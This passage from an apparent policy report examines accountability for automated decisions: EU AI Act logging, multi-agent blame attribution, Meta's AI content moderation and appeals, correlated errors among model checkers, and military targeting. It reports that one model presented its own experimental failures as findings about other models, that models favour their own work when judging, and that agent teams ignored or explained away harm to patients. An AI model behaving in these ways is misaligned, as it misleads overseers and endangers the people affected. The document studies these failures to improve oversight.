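The large middle column is the most informative. Many documents mentioned human review or rollback without specifying when the review happened or what the rollback could undo. Shi and DiFranzo used fairly strict criteria. An agent that merely retried a failed task did not count as having recovery, and a feedback form did not count as a way to contest. The only document that clearly met their test for contesting was a general design framework that did not describe an agent.

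The counts cover only what developers publish, and one person did the coding, with no second coder to check it. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints process. The other 17 documents showed a similar pattern, but that is a small sample.

Shi and DiFranzo's distinction between a trace and accountability evidence is more useful than the counts. A trace records an event, while accountability evidence connects that event to the authority behind it, the policy applied, the party responsible and a procedure that can change the outcome. Suppose an airline's automated booking agent cancels a trip for two people at the request of one of them. Engineers may be able to replay every step. But if the second traveller has no reference number and nobody at the airline is responsible for reviewing the cancellation, the airline does not have to answer to that traveller for it.

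### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems, including software for assessing people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can match faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 contains no such list for credit scoring, so it does not expressly require a bank to log which underwriter approved a refusal or what the underwriter saw. *The Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs without this information fall short of Article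 12 wherever people and AI systems work together. This is one technical reading of the law, and regulators may not adopt it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. The same six-month minimum applies to *providers*, the companies that develop the systems, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

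Six months is short compared with most of the disputes described so far. Michigan's claimants sued almost two years after MiDAS began accusing people of fraud. Both duties also cover only logs the organisation controls. If a vendor runs the model, the bank may control very few of the logs, so its contract with the vendor should give it copies.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Attribution is harder when several AI agents, perhaps from different vendors, contribute to one decision. Du and Chen's proposal, Audita, has each agent sign its messages with a cryptographic key and list the earlier messages it acted on. The system then seals the messages in batches, so that anyone can detect a later change. After something goes wrong, Audita first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then searches for the smallest set of messages that would have averted the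 harm if they had been different, and reruns the events to confirm this. Each message in the set receives a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 ÷ (messages in the set + other messages held fixed during the test)

Suppose two agents independently raise false fraud alerts about a loan applicant, and either alert is enough for a refusal. Correcting only one alert would not reverse the refusal, so a method that tests each agent separately would clear both agents. Correcting both alerts leads to approval, so the smallest set of corrections that reverses the refusal contains two messages, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Audita also compares each agent's conduct with its listed duties. An agent that contributed to the harm without breaching a duty counts as involved but not culpable.

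Du and Chen tested this on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with some deliberately planted faults. They measured each method's error as the distance between the responsibility it assigned and the true assignment. Audita's error was 0.170, or 0.159 in a version that was not given the correct answers to the problems. The best existing method, based on Shapley values, had an error of 0.223, and a language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

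The "true" assignment of responsibility was based on the same theory that Audita uses, so the test probably favours Audita. All the quantitative evidence comes from simulations, and Du and Chen have not tried it on production systems. On 184 existing logs from which nothing could be rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language models. When the researchers changed only the list of duties, the findings of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases, so whoever writes that list has a great deal of influence over who is blamed.

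The signed record may be useful sooner than the calculation. When Du and Chen inserted forged messages into an unsigned copy of the log, Audita blamed an innocent agent in all 450 tests. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed version. An institution that controls the log others will use to judge it has a motive to edit that log.

### Surveillance of staff and customers

A record of how long an underwriter kept a payslip open also shows how fast the underwriter works, and a complete loan file contains the applicant's salary, debts and spending. Staff and customers can reasonably object to both.

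*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Twenty-two per cent said that employees had changed their behaviour, often by becoming more careful. One respondent described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet performance targets and changed them back after the audit. The survey is weak evidence of how common any of this is, because respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience. It does suggest that the objection to record-keeping concerns accuracy as well as privacy. For example, underwriters who know that their managers count opened documents can open them all without reading them.

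Shi and DiFranzo also reject logging everything. They propose a single record from which each person sees only what their role requires. An applicant would see the inputs, the reasons and how to get a review, and an auditor would see the versions, permissions and overrides. A bank could add a rule that line managers see reading times only as office averages, and that only someone investigating a disputed case can see individual times. This would preserve the evidence but make it much less useful for ranking staff.

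Deciding how long to keep the record is harder, because deleting it early protects everyone who never complains but harms those who discover a mistake late. The bank can keep the inputs, versions and authorisations for as long as a customer could sue, delete screen copies and reading times sooner, and suspend deletion once a dispute begins. An applicant who complains after the screen copies are deleted can still prove that the agent misread the payslip, but may not be able to prove that the underwriter never had a chance to notice the error.

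## Providing reasons and appeals when content moderation is automated

Online platforms make far more decisions than lenders or insurers do, and most of those decisions are too minor to take to court. When a platform removes a post or account, the user therefore depends mainly on the platform's stated reasons and its appeals process. Platforms increasingly use software to make the original decision, give the reasons and handle the appeal.

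### How platforms automated the chain

*Content moderation* means enforcing a platform's rules about what people may post. A policy team writes these rules. A case starts when a user reports a post or software flags it. A first reviewer, often employed by an outside contractor, removes the post or leaves it up. Harder cases go to specialists. The user can then appeal to the platform and sometimes to an outside body.

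Platforms first automated flagging. Matching software compares new images with images reviewers have already judged, and *classifiers* estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Platforms then let the software remove posts by itself when its confidence score was high enough. Later, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models classified them as breaking no rule with high confidence. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* notes that this gave reviewers more time for doubtful posts.

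Software has also decided appeals. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a case that reached the Board, an independent panel that Meta set up to review its decisions. Meta's software removed a video of a strike in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, and no person looked at either decision.

In another case, a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and matching software removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. The appeals restored individual posts but did not stop the software from removing other copies, much as Australia's tribunal cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time.

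### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and more on advanced AI systems. It said one system had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams in early tests, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. On the same day, it began releasing an AI assistant worldwide that can tell users why a post was removed and how to appeal. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta uses thousands of contractors and had not said how many it would cut.

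According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), an AI system would take over only after it had consistently beaten the existing methods in every test, and people would still make the final decision on appeals against account bans.

In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta planned for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times's sources expected this to save billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the motive and said that language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports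 one insider's view that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too weak for such a rapid change.

The complaints were sharper by late November. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that other employees said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that it had become harder for users to get mistakes fixed. Meta repeated its 13 and 10 per cent figures and said that users could appeal. The employees were anonymous and may have wanted to protect their colleagues' jobs, but Meta has a financial interest too, and outsiders cannot check its figures.

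### What 13 per cent fewer mistakes could mean

An outsider checking Meta's claim would first need to know how Meta counted mistakes. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 do not. An AI system that finds 10 per cent more violations correctly removes 990. If "13 per cent fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrong removals, that number falls from 100 to 87. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10 to 8.7 per cent, but because the system removes about 1,084 posts in total, the number of wrong removals falls only to about 94.

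The strength of the claim also depends on which human reviewers the system was compared with. Meta says that before it deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Beating them would be more impressive than beating contractors working at normal speed. Meta would also need to say who decided the right answers, how many posts it tested, and how the results varied by language and type of content, since a large improvement on scams could hide a worse result on political satire.

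Meta regularly publishes its *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts, and that the measure covers most but not all of the company's enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision as more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, it was around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

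The improvement on Instagram fits Meta's claim about its new systems. But precision also covers decisions by older software and human reviewers, and Meta had been trying to reduce wrong removals since January 2025 by using automation more selectively. By Meta's count, 8 or 9 in every 100 removals are still wrong. Averages can also hide short periods with more errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled wrong removals.

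### Ten million decisions a day

Suppose a platform makes ten million decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which wrongs up to 100,000 people. Suppose also that 20 per cent of those people appeal, along with 0.5 per cent of everyone else. If a proper human review takes five minutes, a reviewer with 390 minutes a day can decide 78 appeals. The second column of figures uses an error rate of 9 per cent, close to Meta's figure for removals.

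| | 1% of decisions wrong | 9% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 49,500 | 45,500 |
| All appeals | 69,500 | 225,500 |
| Share of appeals that should succeed | 29% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions that nobody appeals | 80,000 | 720,000 |
| Reviewers on duty each day | About 890 | About 2,890 |

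The appeal rates are invented, but the volumes are realistic. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that, by its own count, Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million posts on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, according to the Oversight Board. At five minutes per appeal, Meta would have needed about 3,100 reviewers on duty every day.

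Having people decide appeals on this scale is expensive but possible for a company that already uses thousands of contractors. Meta could reduce the cost by having people decide every appeal against an account ban but only a smaller share of appeals over single posts. More accurate first decisions would help even more, because most of the wronged people in both columns never appeal.

### Reasons and complaints under European law

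Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account to send the user a *statement of reasons*. In it, the platform must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose whether software detected the post or helped to decide the case, and explain how to challenge the outcome.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. The platform must have qualified staff supervise decisions on these complaints and may not decide them solely by automated means. The Act does not specify how much of the work a person must do, so it has the same weakness as the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions.

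By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users might not otherwise have obtained these nearly 50 million corrections. As with insurance refusals, the reversal rate is not the error rate. The Commission's total also does not show how many of the complaints a person read.

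Enforcement of the complaint rules has been slow. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta was breaking them. Weatherbed reported for The Verge that the Commission objected to "confusing" obstacles for people who wanted to flag illegal content or challenge a decision, and to *dark patterns* (designs that mislead users). After a preliminary finding, the company can reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

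### When platforms withhold the evidence

Users who lose an internal complaint or choose not to make one can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The platform pays most of the cost and must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results of one such body, based in Dublin, for the year to March 2026. It received more than 24,000 disputes and decided about 10,200, taking 65 days on average. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content. It disagreed more often when the platform had left a post up (63 per cent) than when the platform had removed one (52 per cent), so removing less would not solve the problem. The disputes are not a random sample. Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*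 notes that campaign groups sent in large batches of hateful posts that platforms had declined to remove.

In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not send the content, so the Centre made a *default decision* for the user without examining the case. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. More than 5,000 disputes over suspensions qualified for review, but the Centre had been able to examine fewer than 150 of them by the end of March. It overturned 35 per cent of those suspensions, which suggests that many suspensions are justified, though such a small group may not be typical.

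The Centre asks for the last post that led to a suspension. Some platforms reply that they cannot find it, and others send only the text of the user's profile. The Centre's chief executive told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations". If a platform really can't find the post, it also lacks the records to justify the suspension in its own appeals process.

Winning a dispute may not change anything. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok's handling of disputed content ended up matching the decision of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with around 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. The figures come from User Rights. Some of the writers work there and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the growth of the system. But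 they use the same measure for both companies, and the difference is too large to dismiss.

### Banned accounts and American law

Account bans became the main public complaint about moderation in 2026. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and would lose her accounts. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans decide appeals.

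Meta replied that its older tools, not the new AI systems, had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If so, these cases are not evidence against the language models. But they raise doubts about the appeals, which users describe as automatic even though Meta says people make the final decision. Meta could resolve these doubts by publishing how many ban appeals a person decided and how long each reviewer had the account open.

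Because the Hansons live in Portugal, they should be able to take such a ban to a European dispute body, although Appeals Centre Europe's results suggest they would probably get a default decision. Americans have much weaker protections. Courts have read Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to block most lawsuits over removed posts and closed accounts, and platforms can also claim a constitutional right to choose what they publish. No federal law gives users a general right to reasons or an appeal. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that would require platforms to explain removals, but in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts without deciding whether that requirement is constitutional.

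Contract law offers users little help, because platforms' terms usually give them wide freedom to close accounts. UnitedHealth's policyholders could sue over a sentence in their plan documents that promised human decisions. Meta made its promise about ban appeals on a web page, where it would be harder to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it does not resolve individual complaints. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She complained to the Commission, sent Meta identity documents and wrote to its staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

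### What the Oversight Board can reach

The Oversight Board's charter does not let it accept users' appeals against account bans. It first ruled on a ban on 4 June 2026, and only because Meta referred the case. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Few people would have decided that case differently, so the ruling is weak evidence of how often Meta's bans are right.

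The Board used the case to criticise the wider system. It had received more than 750 eligible comments, largely from people who said that Meta had banned them without giving a reason they understood. Many had their appeals rejected within moments. The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process, a problem that also affects other checks on AI systems. It wanted users to be able to explain in writing why the ban was wrong, and platforms to prioritise human review in borderline cases. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these as general principles and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

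A written explanation can give the reviewer a fact that was missing from the first review. At the Board's urging, Meta had earlier let people who appealed hate-speech removals choose a reason. Eight in ten did so in February 2024, and a third of those said the post was a joke. A reviewer, human or software, can reread the post with that in mind, though people who break the rules can also claim to be joking.

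In the same case, the journalist got Meta to act on the threats only by complaining to employees she knew, and the Board observed that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. In November, one Meta employee told the Guardian that even knowing someone at the company often no longer helps.

### Sparing reviewers and treating cases alike

Human moderation also has serious drawbacks. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), an essay from a digital rights group critical of automated moderation, accepts that software can relieve badly paid moderators who have to look at extremely disturbing material. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who complains that critics object to people doing this work because it traumatises them, and to AI doing it because jobs and accountability are lost.

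Software can also treat like cases alike. Two moderators may disagree about the same photograph, but a single model with fixed settings is more likely to give the same answer twice. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could help users whose languages few moderators read.

But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, as the matching software did with the Colombian cartoon. EFF cites leaked Meta documents in which algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. Language models may do much better than those older tools, but confirming this would require results for each language.

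Both arguments for automation are stronger for first reviews than for appeals. In the example with a 1 per cent error rate, having a person spend five minutes on every decision would take about 128,000 reviewers on duty each day, compared with about 890 for the appeals. A platform could therefore spare most moderators from repetitive and disturbing work and still have a person decide every appeal. According to heise online, Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, so if people stop deciding appeals, later models will have fewer human judgments to learn from as slang and satire change.

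## Keeping checks independent when the checkers are automated

The Oversight Board's point about appeals was that sending the same information through the same automated process achieves little. This applies to every check that an institution automates. Banks commonly have one employee enter a large payment and another release it, and insurers often send expensive claims to a second examiner. The second person may notice a mistake that the first made when tired or hurried. Fraud is also harder because it takes two dishonest people. The second person has a job to lose too, and so has a reason to object.

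A second check loses much of its value when the same model performs both. If the model misunderstood a document the first time, it will often misunderstand it again, so a forged payslip that gets past the first check will probably get past the second. Anyone who can edit the model's instructions also controls both checks. Using two models trained in similar ways helps less than one might expect.

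### The arithmetic of two checkers

Let *p* be the probability that a checker misses an error, and let *r* be the correlation between two checkers' misses. If *r* is 0, knowing that one checker missed an error does not help to predict whether the other did. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same errors. For two checkers with the same *p*:

probability that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the probability that independent checkers both miss an error, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. With *p* at 10 per cent, independent checkers both miss 1 per cent of errors. If *r* is 0.6, they both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 per cent. Out of 1,000 wrong decisions, one checker alone would let 100 through, two independent checkers 10, and two correlated checkers 64. The second correlated checker still catches 36 of the 100 errors the first one misses, but an institution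 that assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors more than sixfold.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which take time and can lead staff to ignore warnings. It uses a single average for *r*, although two checkers might share few mistakes on ordinary claims but nearly all their mistakes on claims in an unfamiliar language. It also omits influence between the checkers, such as when a second reviewer sees the first one's approval and checks less carefully.

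The most important omission is the source of the error. If the same model makes and checks a decision, the errors it has to catch are the ones it is prone to make. Its *p* may be far higher for those errors than for ones that testers invented.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A low error rate, such as the one Meta reports for its moderation models, therefore does not show that a model would be a good second checker for another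 accurate model.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the correlation was 0.60.

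Adding more models brings little improvement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For nine models, this gives about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Rewording the instructions made little difference. In Kohli's analysis, cases being hard for everyone explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. The human annotators shared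 mistakes too, though less than the models did.

Whether a panel beats its best member depends on the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. By contrast, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 model configurations outperformed every individual configuration, although its votes were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

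None of these tasks involved a loan or an insurance claim, so the correlations are only a rough guide to what a bank would find. The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Models from different families (product labels) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Models from the same family (product labels) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
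| Leading models from three companies (choosing the better response) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| The same model giving identical answers | 1 | 10.0% |

Hossain and colleagues did find one pairing with a low error correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones. But the small models were wrong about 34 per cent of the time, so the formula has to allow for unequal error rates. Its first term becomes the product of the two rates, and the second uses the square root of p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂). Two leading models that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, would agree on a wrong answer in about 4.8 per cent of cases and disagree in 6.5 per cent. Replacing one of them with a small model would reduce the shared errors to about 3.6 per cent, but the two would disagree in 35 per cent of cases. Someone would have to settle all those disagreements, which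 is a lot of work for a modest reduction in shared errors.

### Models that judge their own work

A model can also favour its own output, as people do. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marking model, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched the key. Shared mistakes can produce this bias without any loyalty or vanity, and telling the marking model to be impartial would not remove it.

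Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it.

A model's bias towards its own work would matter less if the work were reliably good. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own employees' jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Another employer might have accepted some of the work.

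In an earlier round of the test, one model misjudged its own results. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, with about the same background information as a new employee and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A lending agent could similarly treat payslips it had failed to read as evidence of low income. If the same model audited the agent's work, it might well accept that interpretation.

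### Teams of agents

Besides making correlated errors, several checkers can fail because each assumes that a problem belongs to someone else. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it happens to AI agents.

In their main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. The researchers repeated most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Claude models and measured the share of sepsis cases the finished software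 caught.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. Greater capability did not consistently go with a larger gap. When the agents instead built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

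The agents' transcripts show a possible reason for the gap. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm when they did discover it. Instead, agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to others. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results less well.

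Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. It worked better to appoint one of the programmers as *safety lead*, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it, or to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work.

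| Arrangement (sepsis task, average over the models) | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety specification | 15 |
| Single agent | 24 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |

The effect of each measure alone varied across models, and only the combination was reliable. Even with the combination, Opus 4.6 remained about 8 points below the single agent on the recommender. A third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, gave broadly similar results for Opus 4.1.

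A bank or an insurer should not expect gaps of the same size. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, and they deliberately made the goals conflict. All the models came from one company. The agents had no professional licence, regulator or career, which give a human underwriter reasons to speak up. The researchers also used a Claude model to read the transcripts, which carries the risk of related checkers described in the studies of correlated errors. But the sepsis scores came from cases with known answers, so the gap does not depend on that model's judgment.

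The experiment is more relevant to a lender that uses one agent to read payslips, a second to summarise the file and a third to draft the letter. Each agent can do its own task well while none compares the final decision with the applicant's real income, as happened in the invented benefits office after its helpline officer had gone. The lender can apply the same remedy fairly easily by making one person or agent responsible for testing complete decisions. It would probably want this checker to be able to stop a decision but not to rewrite the others' work. If the checker is an agent that runs on the same model as the others, it may examine the right part of a decision and still miss the errors they missed.

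### Reading every case

Automated checkers can read every file, which is a large advantage over human auditors. Suppose a lender makes 50,000 decisions a month and gets 2 per cent of them, or 1,000, wrong. Auditors who read a random 400 files at six minutes each spend 40 hours and find about eight errors. An automated checker that shares many of the deciding model's weaknesses might catch only 40 per cent of the errors, but that is 400 a month. If it also flags 5 per cent of the correct decisions, staff will have 2,850 flagged files to read, which takes about 285 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. That seems worth the extra work, since the lender can correct the decisions of 392 more applicants each month.

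The automated checker may also be better than a person at reading a single file. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic papers with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' view matters because an AI judge would be unreliable on this question. King and Worthington also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

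Software can already review work at this volume. A large AI conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Having both people and software review the work is a better model for a lender than having software check its own decisions. The lender's automated checker misses 600 errors a month, and the auditors' 400 files will contain about five of them. Those five can reveal a kind of mistake that both the deciding model and its checker fail to detect.

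### Ways to restore independence

An institution can make a check more independent by changing the checker, what the checker looks at, or whom the checker answers to.

| Change | Main cost | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model of similar ability | A second vendor's fees | Mistakes peculiar to one model, and some of its preference for its own work | Mistakes that leading models share |
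| Different evidence | Time and fees to consult an employer, a register or the original document | Misread, outdated or forged information | A bad rule applied to correct facts |
| A different reporting line | Salaries outside the department, and slower launches | Problems that the department's managers would rather not find | Anything the checkers lack the skill or data to see |
| A random human sample | Skilled staff time for each file | Unfamiliar kinds of error, including bad rules | Most individual errors |

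Using a different model is the easiest way to make a check more independent, but often the least useful by itself. In the earlier example of a $3,900 payslip that an agent recorded as $2,900, a second model that saw only the summary would approve the refusal, whichever company had built the model. If the second model read the payslip itself, it might catch the misreading. A reply from the employer would also expose a forged payslip. Using different evidence is therefore usually better where a decision depends on a few facts that someone can verify. It would have caught many of Robodebt's false debts, because payslips showed what people had earned in each fortnight.

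Different evidence does not help a checker that is not free to use it. A claims director judged on savings might choose both models, write their instructions and see the audit results first. Putting the chief risk officer, or an outside auditor who reports to the board, in charge of the checker removes some of the director's influence. But this does little good unless the checker can also suspend a faulty process. Shi and DiFranzo found that developers seldom document such checks clearly, so outsiders can rarely confirm that they exist.

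Of the four changes, only the human sample lets the institution estimate how many errors survive all the automated checks. As with insurance refusals, the auditors have to draw the files at random and judge them without seeing the models' answers. If they read only flagged files, they will never see the errors that the checkers share.

An institution can also measure the correlation between its own checkers. It gives both of them the same planted errors and counts how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 40 out of 400, independent checkers should both miss about four. If both miss 26, the shared rate is 6.5 per cent, and rearranging the formula gives:

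r = (0.065 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.6

The planted errors should include real mistakes by the deciding model, which auditors and successful appeals can supply. The institution needs to repeat the test when either vendor updates its model, because two checkers that differed last year may have become more alike.

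## Keeping target verification answerable in a military chain

Armed forces check a target several times before they strike it, but all the checks can miss the same mistake if they rely on the same database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. An American database still listed the building as part of a naval base, though it had been separated from the base about ten years earlier. People already vet and approve American targets, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike.

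### The targeting chain

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes six phases of American targeting. A commander sets objectives, analysts develop and rank targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides, crews carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. The table separates the roles that matter most for accountability.

| Role | What people contribute | What software now does |
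|---|---|---|
| Target development | Identify a site and record why it is a military objective | Suggests sites, supplies coordinates and ranks them |
| Vetting of intelligence | Check that the record is accurate and current | Compares satellite images if someone asks; warns about old entries |
| Harm estimate | Estimate how many civilians a strike would kill | Models the blast, using what the record says about the site |
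| Legal advice | Check that the target is lawful | Can summarise documents for the lawyer |
| Approval | Decide whether to strike, and answer for it | Officially nothing |
| Strike | Launch the weapon | Guides the missile to its coordinates |
| Damage assessment | Establish what the weapon hit | Helps to evaluate the result |
| Investigation | Question those involved and find the cause | Can supply logs |

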